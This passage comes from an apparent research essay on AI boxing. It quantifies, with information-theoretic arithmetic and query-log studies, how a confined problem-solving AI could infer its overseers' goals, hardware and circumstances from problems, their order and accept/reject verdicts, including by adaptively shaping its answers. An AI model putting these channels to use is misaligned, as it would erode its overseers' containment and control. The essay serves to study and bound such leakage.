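An agenda that changes gives the solver more than 10 bits to learn. Suppose that each January the institute keeps its agenda with probability 0.9, and otherwise switches to one of the other 1,023 at random. By the chain rule, the entropy of the agenda's history is 10 bits for the first year plus about 1.47 bits for each January after that. About 0.47 of those bits concern whether the institute switched, and the rest concern which agenda it chose. Over 20 years the history contains about 38 bits, and a solver that can identify each new agenda within the year will learn nearly all of them. The rate at which goals change therefore limits how fast they can leak in the long run, but the leak can continue for as long as they keep changing.

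Changing the agenda more often makes the current one harder to identify but leaks more information overall. Suppose the institute with two agendas tosses a coin after every ten problems to decide which to pursue next. After seeing all ten, the solver still guesses the current agenda wrong 27% of the time. But the year now contains 100 separate decisions, and the problems leak between 16 and 29 bits about them in total, compared with at most 1 bit if the agenda never changed. Frequent changes would therefore make it harder for the solver to tailor an answer to what the institute currently wants, but easier to study how the institute's goals have changed, if the changes aren't random.

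Boreale and colleagues analysed the case where only the starting point is secret. They used hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state changes from step to step and each observation depends on the current state. Two starting states may look identical in any single observation but produce different sequences, as when two agendas begin with the same kinds of problems and diverge in the follow-ups. The solver's error still converges exponentially as the solver watches more sequences from the same start, but lengthening the sequences beyond a certain point doesn't distinguish any more starting states.

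### When the solver's answers influence the next problem

So far the solver has been a passive observer, but its answers can affect what the institute asks next. Backes and Köpf, writing about attacks that measure a device's timing or power use, distinguish attackers who choose each message the device processes based on earlier measurements from attackers who can neither see nor control the messages. The solver falls somewhere in between, because it can't write the next problem but can return an answer that makes some follow-ups more likely than others.

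An answer that the solver computes from earlier observations contains no new information about the agenda, so the chain rule still holds, but the answer can make the next problem more revealing. For example, there might be four equally likely agendas, two in energy and two in medicine, and a first problem that reveals only the field. One style of answer prompts a follow-up problem that distinguishes the two energy agendas but not the two medical ones, and another style does the reverse. A solver that always uses the same style learns 1.5 bits on average, while one that chooses its style after seeing the field learns all 2 bits. A habit picked up in training would have the same effect as an intentional choice.

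Adaptivity therefore undermines estimates based on how the institute behaved with an earlier, less adaptive solver, but worst-case ceilings still hold. If the maximal leakage from each problem is at most ℓ bits, whatever happened in earlier problems, then the total from *n* problems is at most *n*ℓ bits, even if the solver adapts.

For a secret with two values, Issa and Wagner, in *An Adaptive Composition Theorem for Maximal Leakage for Binary Inputs*, found the exact maximum. With the same limit ℓ on every problem, it is

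log₂ [2 − (2 − 2^ℓ)ⁿ].

At the two-agenda example's 0.263 bits per problem, ten problems can leak at most 0.92 bits, while the plain sum gives 2.63. An observer can reach this maximum without adapting at all, if each problem reveals the agenda outright with probability 0.2 and otherwise reveals nothing. (The same holds in differential privacy, a standard for releasing statistics about people, where the worst case is also non-adaptive.)

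Issa and Wagner also showed that, for a given maximal leakage per problem, convergence is fastest with this all-or-nothing pattern and slowest with a symmetric tilt, such as 0.6 against 0.4. After ten problems, the solver's error would be about 5% with the all-or-nothing pattern and 27% with the symmetric tilt. In the long run the rates of convergence differ by a factor of about eleven, so an institute that knows only the maximal leakage of each problem should plan for the faster rate. It would also have to ensure that the leakage limit holds for every follow-up, including follow-ups to answers nobody has seen yet.

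## What the choice and order of formal problems give away

In most of the calculations so far, the solver sees only a problem's family, which carries at most 4 bits of information. But to solve a problem, it has to read the whole problem, including every number that somebody at the institute chose.

### One problem, part by part

Kletzander, Mannelli Mazzoli and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Column Generation and Large Neighborhood Search for Bus Driver Scheduling*, divide a day's bus trips among drivers. Without its words, their problem is roughly as follows. There is a list of intervals, each with a start time, an end time and two places. The solver must divide the intervals into blocks so as to minimise the sum, over all blocks, of

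2 max(*w*, 390) + *t* + *r* + 30*c* + 180*d*.

Here *t* is a block's total length, *w* is that length without certain gaps, *r* is the time spent moving between places outside the intervals, *c* is the number of switches from one chain of intervals to another, and *d* is the number of gaps of 180 or more. In each block, *t* can be at most 840, *w* at most 600, and the time inside intervals at most 540. After at most 240 units of time inside intervals, the block needs one gap of 30, two of 20, or three of 15.

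This version doesn't mention buses, drivers or Austria, but each part suggests something about the authors.

| Part | In this problem | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | dividing timed trips into blocks | They run a fixed timetable and have already planned the vehicles |
| Size | the number of trips and places | How large the operation is, and perhaps whose it is |
| Constants | 240, 390, 540, 600, 840 | They count time in minutes, and whoever works a block gets tired |
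| Added constraints | one gap of 30, two of 20 or three of 15 | Somebody negotiated this rule |
| Weights | 30 and 180 | How much they dislike switches and long gaps |
| Precision | whole minutes | They are planning for people and traffic, where seconds hardly matter |

These guesses would be right. The limits come from an Austrian collective agreement for private bus companies, and the weights from preferences that the companies' stakeholders agreed with scheduling experts. One split shift, with its unpaid gap of at least three hours, adds at least 360 to the total, as much as two extra hours of paid work. The 390 is the minimum paid time in minutes, since drivers who work less than six and a half hours are still paid for six and a half. The trip times count minutes from midnight, so they also show the time of day. In one example, the first bus leaves at 400, or 6:40 a.m.

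A single constant, such as a threshold that could be any of the 1,440 minutes in a day, can carry up to 10.5 bits, slightly more than the institute's whole agenda. If the authors use only multiples of 30, the maximum falls to about 5.6 bits.

Size alone can identify a network. *A Compact Cycle Formulation for the Multiperiodic Event Scheduling Problem* (2025) uses six timetabling networks, the largest of which, Switzerland, has 140 stations and 80 lines. For an observer who knows the list and thinks all six equally likely, the number of stations provides 2.25 of the 2.58 bits needed to identify one. Only Athens and Erding have the same number of stations, 51, but Athens has 4 lines and Erding has 21. The network's shape might also help. *Extracting the multimodal fingerprint of urban transportation networks* (2020) characterises 15 world cities by how their streets, railways and other transport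 networks interconnect.

It is less clear that a solver could make such guesses. MIPLIB 2017, a public library of real optimisation problems, distributes them only as algebra. For *Constructing Industrial-Scale Optimization Modeling Benchmark*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) had experts write plain-language descriptions of 223 of its more than 1,300 problems. The experts looked for repeated blocks of constraints, regular coefficients and patterns in which variables occur together, and they could usually work out what a problem was for. But they chose problems they could translate reliably, and they also had variable names, short descriptions and sometimes the original papers, so they would have learned less from the algebra alone.

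They also knew what industrial problems tend to look like. A solver that has never heard of a bus can't infer that the problem is about bus drivers, but it might still form a crude model of a human by inferring that whatever works these blocks needs regular rest, can't work longer than a certain time and objects to long gaps in the middle.

### Dalrymple's test

The bus problem would fail the test mentioned earlier, that inputs should be just as likely in a universe where octopus-like minds had built the AI. David Dalrymple, who posts as davidad, imagined those minds as made of silicon compounds, in a universe where atoms obey the Bohr model, an early theory that physicists replaced long ago. He chose the minds to rule out clues about human psychology, and the different atoms to rule out clues about our chemistry and biology.

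His best example is self-play in Go. A simulator that applies Newton's laws to semi-rigid objects with randomly generated shapes is riskier but more useful. Large collections of web text and video fail badly.

The test matters because a deterministic computation gives the same result in any universe, so only its inputs can reveal which universe it is in. In the terms used earlier, passing the test means that the channel matrix has identical rows for our world and the octopus world.

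Passing the test would hide what kind of beings pose the problems, but not necessarily their plans. Suppose human and octopus institutes are equally likely to pursue agenda A or agenda B, and both pose scheduling problems under A and graph colouring under B. A scheduling problem then reveals the agenda but not which kind of institute posed it. *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy*, a later post that builds on Dalrymple's argument, puts zero probability on an AI learning virology if nobody gives it any. That seems plausible for a subject the designers can leave out, but an institute can't leave out its own goals as easily, because they determine which problems it sends. A later section considers whether useful problems could ever pass the test.

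Inputs can also seem to pass when they don't. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers told a language model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers sometimes showed a preference for cats too. The effect may be specific to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that takes relatively little compute. Still, an institute that had a language model write its practice problems couldn't clear them just by checking that they contained no words.

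### Does the arithmetic give away the hardware?

One commenter objected to Dalrymple's argument on the grounds that rounding errors reveal how a processor divides up a long sum. Most computers store fractions with a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of additions can change a sum. In an example from *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (Zhang, Foerster and colleagues, 2024), with rounding to whole numbers at each step, 100.4 + 0.4 + 0.5 comes to 102 when added from the left and 101 when added from the right. The commenter thought that such errors might help an AI guess the hardware's design, and perhaps where to attack it.

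Dalrymple replied that binary floating-point numbers, which store digits and an exponent, are probably natural everywhere. Early machines such as ENIAC used ten-digit decimals, and he took the later switch to binary as evidence that other civilisations would end up using it too. The commenter pointed to finer details, such as subnormals, a special way of storing numbers very close to zero. Dalrymple expected at least 10% of alien computers to have those. He conceded that designers should filter out the extra data that can accompany a "not a number" result, because it varies between manufacturers. The commenter answered that every such detail gives away a few bits of information, and that these add up.

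The commenter has a point about the counting. If exactly 10% of alien computers had subnormals, finding them would give an AI 3.3 bits about where it was. But those bits are about the machine, and if the institute uses the same computer whatever its agenda, the rounding errors have no mutual information with the agenda.

Later research shows that rounding does identify hardware. Zhang and colleagues could tell which graphics processor (GPU) was running a model from its outputs, with 83.9% to 100% accuracy when they knew the model and up to three times the accuracy of chance when they didn't. They had candidate GPUs to compare against, which a solver wouldn't have. *Hawkeye* (2026) comes closer to the commenter's scenario. It recovers the order in which a GPU adds numbers by feeding it products that cancel out, then checking which groups can cancel without changing the final bits.

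A result in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) is more worrying for the institute. Language models on GPUs usually gave identical results under identical conditions, but the results could change with the number, though not the content, of other requests in the same batch. A solver that shared its processor with the institute's other jobs might therefore be able to detect how busy the institute was, which is information about people.

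Dalrymple thought a laboratory could make its computations deterministic with no noticeable slowdown. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists one system that makes repeated training runs match with 2% overhead, so he seems about right on that point. Hiding the hardware adds more overhead. The paper's own method makes training bit-for-bit identical on AMD and NVIDIA processors, but increases the time per step by 11.8% to 60.5% on larger inputs. The number format would presumably remain visible.

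### From one problem to a sequence

Even if each problem reveals little, the way one leads to the next can reveal a lot. Suppose the institute poses the bus problem but hasn't decided how much weight to give split shifts. It tries 512 on a scale from 0 to 1,023, looks at the schedule, decides the weight is too high, and tries 256. It keeps halving the range, trying 128, 192, 160, 176, 184, 180, 182, and 181.

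The solver is never told what the institute thought of any schedule, but the move from 512 to 256 shows that 512 was too high, and the move from 128 to 192 shows that 128 was too low. After ten problems only 180 and 181 are left, so the solver has learned 9 of the 10 bits that specify the weight. The first problem alone reveals none of these bits, because the institute would have started at 512 whatever the weight was.

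*Private Sequential Learning* (Tsitsiklis, Xu and Xu, 2018) analysed searches like this, with an observer who sees the questions but not the answers. In one of its examples, the observer is the database, which answers every question but doesn't know how much weight the questioner gives to each of several goals. The solver is in much the same position. The paper found that a questioner can limit the observer's chance of getting close to the target to 1 in *L* by asking at most about 2*L* extra questions. For the ten-question search above, a limit of 1 in 8 would take up to 23 questions. *Optimal query complexity for private sequential learning against eavesdropping* (2019) settled how many questions are needed and extended the model to noisy answers.

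Less systematic follow-ups can also be revealing. If the bus problem comes back with one new constraint, the last schedule probably broke a rule that nobody had thought to write down. A problem that keeps returning with slightly different data is probably routine work, and the differences show how the operation is changing, for example from 140 stations to 143. An exact repeat is more likely to mean that somebody lost the answer, is checking the solver, or doesn't know that another department already asked.

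Abandoned lines of work are harder to interpret. A dozen refinements followed by nothing could mean that the institute succeeded or that it ran out of money. Later problems may reveal which, for example by taking the last answer as given.

A change of subject can reveal the most when the old and new problems share data. Suppose the institute has been timetabling a network of 140 places, then sends a different kind of problem, in which some quantity runs down along each route and the solver must choose a few places to refill it. By itself, the new problem could be about almost anything. But if it uses the same 140 places and distances, the client is probably thinking of buying battery buses.

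Taking away the solver's clock doesn't prevent any of this, because the solver still sees the order in which problems arrive. Ten different problems can arrive in about 3.6 million orders, so the order alone can carry up to 21.8 bits.

### What people leave behind

An observer can sometimes infer people's goals without watching them. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot whose owner, Alice, tells it to go to a door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. Because Alice has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, the robot can infer that she has been avoiding it and so presumably wants it unbroken.

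Their algorithm considers different goals *θ* that Alice might have had. For each, it works out how she might have spent the last *T* steps, assuming that she usually but not always acts in her own interest. The probability of the state *s*₀ in which the robot finds the room is then

*p*(*s*₀|*θ*) = Σ *p*(path|*θ*),

where the sum runs over all paths that end in *s*₀. The algorithm looks for goals that make this probability high, with some allowance for what was plausible beforehand. In one small simulated world, a robot with no instructions found two apples in a basket and inferred that it should pick more. In another, a battery was missing and a toy train was running, so the robot inferred that Alice wanted to keep the train going.

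The method failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, because finding it unbroken then revealed nothing about her wishes. What the robot inferred also depended on how long it assumed she had been there. For example, if she had gathered only two apples in 100 steps, she couldn't have cared much about apples.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats the state of the room as a choice, because people could have left it in many other states. By the same reasoning, a set of problems is a choice from all the sets the institute could have posed. The data in a problem can also reflect people's choices. Transit lines run where people once wanted to go, so a map of the network contains information about passengers even if the objective doesn't include them.

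The same limits apply here. If an institute poses hundreds of timetabling problems and none about fares, the absence of fares reveals something only if the institute might have been expected to ask about them, much as with the distant vase. Ten problems on one subject also mean more if they are posed within a week than over ten years, and a solver without a clock may be unable to distinguish the two cases.

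Shah and colleagues also assumed that the robot knows how its world works, because otherwise it can't easily tell what people did from what would have happened anyway. A solver that knows only mathematics lacks this knowledge about buses, but it knows which problems are hard. Kletzander and colleagues note that the complicated rules slow down their exact method, and the solver could discover this itself. If the institute keeps the break rules in every version of the problem despite the extra work, the solver can infer, without knowing what a break is, that somebody cares about them.

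## What search and query logs have revealed

The solver's guesses about bus drivers are hypothetical. The nearest real evidence comes from the logs that search engines, chatbots and public databases keep of what people ask. Researchers and journalists have used such logs to work out who was asking, what they intended to do and how their institutions worked. They have had the most success with identity, some with intentions, and little with institutions.

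### Who is asking

In the summer of 2006, AOL published more than 20 million web searches by about 650,000 of its users, along with the results they clicked on, for researchers to use. It replaced each user's name with a number, but the number stayed the same across three months of searches. User 4417749 had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, several people called Arnold, and homes sold in a subdivision in Gwinnett County. The New York Times used these searches to identify Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, who confirmed that they were hers, according to a passage quoted in Schneier's *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data* (2006). AOL withdrew the file within days, but copies had already spread.

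Identifying one person among 300 million Americans takes about 28 bits of information. In this case, many of those bits came from place names and a surname, which a formal problem wouldn't contain. One identified user is also too few to estimate how often identification would succeed.

*I know what you did last summer* (2007) measured the risk more systematically. It used simple classifiers, programs that sort things into categories, to predict a user's gender, age and location from a sequence of searches. Combining the predictions gave a list of candidate users 300 to 600 times shorter than chance would, or 8.2 to 9.2 bits of information about who was searching. In a log the size of AOL's, that would still leave 1,000 to 2,200 candidates. The approach remained surprisingly accurate after the researchers removed names and other identifying details.

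More recent evidence comes from chatbot conversations. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), Zaman and Garimella collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They had a language model, Llama 3.3, remove messages in which users stated facts such as their age or religion. The same model then guessed each user's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages.

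They scored the guesses with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines how often the model's guesses are right with what share of each group it finds. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. A simpler statistical model scored 0.52, 0.64 and 0.48, and always guessing the most common group scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23.

This last comparison makes the model look a little better than it should, because F1 heavily penalises a guesser for never naming the smaller groups. The results for each group also imply how often the model was right.

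| Attribute | Always naming the commonest group | Llama 3.3 | Min-entropy leakage achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 43% right | 81% right | 0.91 bits |
| Gender | 66% right | 76% right | 0.20 bits |
| Age bracket | 40% right | 52% right | 0.37 bits |

Zaman and Garimella note that stronger models might extract more, but the country result is probably partly due to easy clues. The filter looked for statements about age, gender, family role, religion and ethnicity, so place names apparently stayed in the text, and many Brazilians were identifiable because they wrote in Portuguese.

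The gain for gender is small because the model tended to attribute technical questions to men. It correctly identified 89% of the men but only half of the women. It also got the nationality wrong for about half of the Pakistanis and a quarter of the Nigerians, often labelling them American or British, and got the age wrong for all 59 users aged 45 or over. For the median man, it settled on the correct gender within the first 5% of his messages, but a model that labelled everyone male would have done just as well.

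People also tell chatbots a lot about themselves directly. Before any filtering, the model flagged 34.5% of 1.24 million messages as containing personal information, most often about work and education, habits, or state of mind. The median user disclosed something personal within the first 14% of their history. Totals can distinguish populations without identifying anyone. For example, state of mind accounted for 16.9% of flagged messages from Brazil, compared with 5% to 10% in the other countries.

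One might hope that formal problems would be safer than conversations because they are terse. The study offers little support for that. A group of 212 Indian participants also donated their Google and YouTube histories, and short searches revealed about as much as long chats. The model did better with searches on gender, religion and income, and better with chats on age, education and voting preference. (The best gender score, 0.90, is less impressive than it looks. Since 174 of the 212 were men, always guessing male would have scored 0.74.)

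*Beyond Memorization* (2023) reported higher success rates for language models that inferred attributes such as location, income and sex from real Reddit profiles. The models' first guess was right up to 85% of the time, and one of their top three guesses was right up to 95% of the time. Using the models cost about 1/100 as much as using human guessers and took about 1/240 of the time. But people write Reddit posts for others to read, so the posts probably reveal more about them than a list of questions would.

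### What they intend

The best evidence on intentions comes from a log of documents that companies looked up. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, runs EDGAR, a public database of listed companies' accounts and other filings. The SEC has published records of which internet addresses downloaded which filings, and when.

Bernard, Blackburne and Thornock (2020), in *Information Flows among Rivals and Corporate Investment*, matched the addresses to 579 listed companies and counted how many of each rival's filings each company downloaded each year from 2004 to 2015. The average was about one filing per rival per year, and the median was zero. An increase of one standard deviation, about five filings, was associated with 55% to 61% higher odds that the company would move to acquire that rival the following year.

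If someone picked one pair of companies heading for a takeover and one pair that wasn't, ranking them by downloads alone would put the right pair first about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Adding the other factors that Bernard and colleagues included, such as the similarity of the two companies' products, raises the figure to more than 89%. But a takeover of one particular rival in one particular year is rare. If the chance were normally 1 in 1,000, odds 60% higher would make it about 1.6 in 1,000, so nearly every suspicion would still be wrong.

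This is closer to the solver's position than the ChatGPT study in one respect, because the prediction uses only counts of who looked at whose filings and ignores what the filings contain. The counts also predicted takeovers of private companies, which don't publish comparable filings. A company that downloaded a listed firm's filings was more likely to buy a private firm in the same industry the next year. Leaving the most sensitive subject out of the queries may therefore not hide it if related subjects remain.

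Downloads also predicted subtler plans. Companies that read more of a rival's filings tended to move closer to its levels of capital and research spending afterwards, while making their products less like its own. *Information Acquisition and Expected Returns* (Li and Sun, 2019) studied investors as a group and found that an unusual number of addresses searching for a company's accounts strongly predicted its later share returns, so the searches seem to have revealed what investors expected.

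Scientific searches would make an even better comparison, because a chemist may search with a molecular structure and a geneticist with a sequence, neither of which contains ordinary words. The literature gives good reasons for keeping scientific and patent searches secret, but measurements of what an observer could learn from them are hard to find.

*Private Collection Matching Protocols* (2022) describes companies that sell data on thousands or millions of chemical compounds. Research teams will pay high prices only if the data include compounds similar to their own target, so they need to check before they buy. Telling the seller the target would reveal what they are working on. By the paper's standard, even the similarity scores between the target and the seller's compounds are an unacceptable leak. Shimizu, Nuida and colleagues used encryption for searches of this kind in *Privacy-preserving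 search for chemical compound databases* (2015).

The worry about gene sequence searches has been legal. *The Patentability of Biomolecules* discusses whether submitting a new sequence to an online tool discloses it to the public, which could invalidate a later patent. The European Patent Office says its own sequence searches are strictly confidential.

In these cases the query itself can contain the secret. A company that looks up an unpublished compound reveals the compound, and the observer has to infer only what it is for. An institute that submits an exact formal model of its new product similarly reveals the product, even if the notation is abstract.

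### How their institution works

Query logs have revealed much less about how institutions work, though the volume of queries seems to reflect their prospects. Bernard and colleagues found that during the US budget crisis of 2011 to 2013, companies that relied on government contracts cut their downloads of rivals' filings by roughly 59% relative to other companies. Manufacturers downloaded about 13% fewer of these filings after sharp cuts in import tariffs exposed them to more foreign competition.

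An observer might be able to reverse this inference and conclude from a quiet year that a company expects hard times. Bernard and colleagues didn't test that, and a quiet year could have many other causes. But if the institute sent 10 problems a week instead of its usual 20 for several months, a solver with some knowledge of budgets would have reason to suspect a cut.

Logs can also expose connections between institutions. Activist investors buy large stakes in companies to force changes. During the period of one study, a US investor who passed 5% ownership had ten days to disclose it, and the share price usually jumped on the news. Flugum, Lee and Souther (2023), in *Shining a Light in a Dark Corner*, looked for other investment firms that took a sudden interest in the target during that gap. A firm counted only if its address was used to download the target's filings just before at least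 two campaigns by the same activist, with no such downloads in the previous 50 days.

Flugum and colleagues found suspicious addresses in 90 of 1,286 campaigns. Users at these addresses had looked up only about 0.1% of other activists' targets during the equivalent periods, so they weren't simply good at predicting activism in general. When the researchers repeated the search with dates a year earlier, they found far fewer such addresses.

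The most likely explanation seems to be that some activists tipped off friendly investors in exchange for support in shareholder votes. Flugum and colleagues concede that the investors might instead have been specialists who detected the campaigns from other signs. Nobody has a list of real tip-offs to check the method against, so its success rate is unknown. It identifies pairs of firms that are probably connected, but how they are connected remains a guess.

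The SEC's newer public logs, which begin in May 2020, leave out searches from the agency's own addresses, according to its *EDGAR Log File Data Sets* (2015). The SEC doesn't explain why on that page, but an investigator's downloads could presumably show which companies the agency was looking into.

### What the observers already knew

All these observers had knowledge that a solver without human models would lack. The reporters who found Thelma Arnold knew that people usually hire landscapers near home. Bernard and colleagues knew which companies owned the addresses, and could learn what a suspicious pattern looked like from a list of actual takeovers. Llama had been trained on a vast amount of human writing, including the stereotypes that led to errors.

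Kumar, Novak and colleagues (2007), in *On Anonymizing Query Logs via Token-based Hashing*, studied an observer who can't read the questions. They took two samples of Yahoo searches, made a week apart, with about three million searches in each. They left one sample readable and replaced every word in the other with a code, always using the same code for the same word. Then they tried to work out which word each code stood for.

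Matching the commonest code to the commonest word, the next commonest to the next, and so on failed badly. What worked was comparing which codes and which words appeared together. If "Tom" often appears with "Cruise" in the readable log, and two codes appear together about as often in the other, that is evidence for a match, and every correct match makes the next one easier. The method recovered 99% of the 1,000 commonest codes and 68% of the 16,000 commonest, counting only those whose words were also common in the readable log. Even a random first guess led to about the same accuracy after enough rounds. (A faster version was less reliable, with accuracy between 70% and 95% for logs made anywhere from a day to two months apart.)

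Many of its mistakes were near misses, such as confusing Avis with Hertz or "retreat" with "getaway", but it also confused "suicide" with "geometry". Strings of digits were very unlikely to match anything unless they were part of something famous, which is somewhat reassuring for an institute whose problems consist mostly of numbers.

Kumar and colleagues needed the readable log for all of this. Without it, they would have known which codes go together but could not have matched any of them to a word. A solver without human models starts in roughly the same position. It can detect that certain constants and constraints recur together, but it has no labelled examples from the human world to compare them with. A public library of industrial problems with descriptions could supply those examples if someone included it in the solver's training.

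The missing background works like the key to a cipher. In the earlier two-agenda example, the solver becomes practically certain of the agenda within a year because it knows that scheduling makes up 60% of the problems under one agenda and 40% under the other. Now suppose it doesn't know which percentage belongs to which agenda and thinks both pairings equally likely. It can count 600 scheduling problems out of 1,000 and still have only an even chance of naming the agenda. If *A* is the agenda, *Y* the year's problems and *K* the pairing, then

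*I*(*A*;*Y*) = 0, but *I*(*A*;*Y*|*K*) ≈ 1 bit.

This protection lasts only until the solver learns the pairing, perhaps from one careless variable name. If it has kept its tally, it then learns the whole bit at once, along with the bit for any earlier year it remembers. Some facts were never protected. If the share of scheduling problems falls from 60% to 40% one January, the solver can tell that the agenda has changed without knowing what either agenda was.

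## What accepting and rejecting answers reveals

A solver without human models can infer little from an institute's constants and constraints. It can interpret verdicts more easily because they concern its own work. When the institute accepts the third of eight bus schedules, the solver knows every detail of all eight and can compare the accepted one with the rest without knowing what a bus is.

Many verdicts reveal nothing new. If the institute asks for the cheapest schedule and the solver can prove that its third candidate is the cheapest, the institute adds no information by accepting it. But if the institute accepts one that costs 2% more, either somebody made a mistake or something missing from the formal problem mattered. The solver can then look for what the accepted schedule has that the cheaper one lacks.

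### Verdicts as noisy choices

To allow for mistakes, researchers often assume that people choose better options more often, but not always. In this *noisily rational* model, if *r*(*c*) is how good option *c* is by the chooser's own standard, the probability of choosing it is

*P*(*c*|*r*) = exp(*β* *r*(*c*)) / Σ exp(*β* *r*(*c*′)),

where the sum runs over all the options *c*′. The number *β* measures how reliable the chooser is. At zero the choice is random, and as *β* grows the chooser almost always takes the best option.

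The solver doesn't know the standard *r*, but it can give each possible standard a probability and update as it did for the families of problems:

*P*(*r*|*c*) ∝ *P*(*c*|*r*) *P*(*r*).

Suppose the solver offers two schedules, one cheaper and one with fewer long gaps. It assigns equal probability to the institute caring mainly about cost and mainly about gaps, and under either standard the better schedule scores one point higher. With *β* at about 2.2, the institute picks the better schedule 90% of the time. If it picks the one with fewer gaps, the solver's probability that it cares mainly about gaps rises from 50% to 90%. A second choice of the same kind raises that probability to about 99%.

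Jeon, Milli and Dragan's *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* applies this model to behaviour that doesn't look like a choice. An observer has to work out which options the person had and what each would have meant for the robot's behaviour. Someone who switches a robot off could have let it carry on, so the robot can infer that they preferred it to stand still. Someone who punishes a robot is probably comparing it with what they expected, so the robot learns that it fell short of expectations, not necessarily that it did badly. The type of feedback is also evidence, because a person who uses the off switch has chosen not to correct the robot or explain what is wrong. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still uses the same model for comparisons, corrections and emergency stops.

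By this reasoning, an institute that rejects all eight schedules has also chosen whatever it would do without them, perhaps keeping its current schedule. The rejection is therefore evidence about a schedule the solver has never seen. But an observer that is wrong about which options the institute considered will draw wrong conclusions. If a tired committee read only the first two candidates, its verdict is not evidence about the other six.

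Real choices don't fit the model exactly. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, examined 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. Giving each of the 32 chatbots a single score couldn't fully explain the votes, because some preferences were cyclic, as when A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. The misfit was small, though, at about 0.003 bits per vote. Xing also showed that choices alone can't separate what people value from what they notice or favour by habit. A solver might therefore predict the institute's verdicts well and still misjudge its considered goals, but predicting the verdicts is enough to undermine Kumar and Garrabrant's audit.

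### How many bits a verdict carries

A choice of one or none from eight carries at most the 3.17 bits calculated earlier, and a yes or no at most 1 bit. If a yes or no is wrong 10% of the time, the maximum falls to

1 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.53 bits.

| Verdict | Most it can carry, in bits | Fewest verdicts that could carry 10 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, never wrong | 1 | 10 |
| Yes or no, wrong 10% of the time | 0.53 | 19 |
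| One or none of eight, never wrong | 3.17 | 4 |
| One of eight, wrong 10% of the time | 2.25 | 5 |

(The last line assumes that a mistaken judge is equally likely to pick any of the other seven.)

A yes-or-no verdict carries a full bit only if the solver considers both outcomes equally likely. If the institute accepts 95% of answers and the solver knows this, a verdict carries at most 0.29 bits on average. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove the same kind of limit for choosing among trained models in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, where a choice among eight carries at most 3 bits. A few bits can still matter a great deal, since, as they point out, a single bit is enough to choose between a perfect candidate and a poor one.

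People's actual judgements tend to carry less information than the maximum. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Each choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer. The time people took carried another 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, since they averaged 2.2 seconds on ties and 1.4 seconds on the easiest pairs. A solver that can measure time could likewise learn a little from how long the institute takes to decide.

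The solver's own answers affect how much it learns. If its eight schedules are nearly identical, the institute's choice among them reveals almost nothing. If each schedule instead suits a different eighth of the 1,024 possible agendas, an error-free choice leaves 128. Three more such choices leave 16, then 2, then 1, so the solver learns the agenda from four problems.

*Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives a similar result for pairwise comparisons. To rank *K* options, a learner needs on the order of *K*² log *K* comparisons if the pairs are random, but only *K* log *K* if it chooses them well. For eight options, that is roughly one-eighth as many comparisons, ignoring constant factors. The learner has to see each result before it picks the next pair, so an institute that returned its verdicts in bulk would remove much of the advantage.

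Jeon, Milli and Dragan suggest that a robot should do this on purpose, by asking for whichever type of feedback it expects to be most informative. In their tests, demonstrations were best early on and comparisons were better for fine-tuning. A solver might do something similar without aiming to. If its training rewards it whenever the institute accepts one of eight candidates, it will probably learn to offer a varied set, because that is more likely to include something the institute likes.

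### Products that learn from acceptance

In an early example from 2002, the computer scientist Thorsten Joachims proposed that search engines could learn from the results people click. Someone who skips the first two results and clicks the third has probably judged it more relevant than those two, so one click yields two comparisons without anyone having to ask the user.

Chatbot developers ask people directly which of two answers they prefer. They train a *reward model* to predict these preferences, then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model typically uses the noisily rational formula with two options, and it is a human model in Kumar and Garrabrant's sense.

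Even very sparse signals are enough for this. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart emojis that people attach to messages from Meta's chatbot. Only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart, so its presence or absence carries at most 0.011 bits per message, but a million messages could carry about 11,000 bits. Han and colleagues trained a model to predict the hearts from a million examples, with extra hearted messages included. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average prediction had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how many hearts users gave.

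Code editors have a much denser signal. Cursor's Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts with a keypress or rejects. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes how Cursor retrains the model on these decisions. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, a suggestion scores 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 25%. To do well, the model therefore has to estimate how likely the programmer is to accept.

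Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needs only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next. The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Jackson and his co-authors presume that the retrained model contains some internal model of the chance of acceptance. If so, training on what programmers accepted and rejected was enough to produce it, without anyone designing it.

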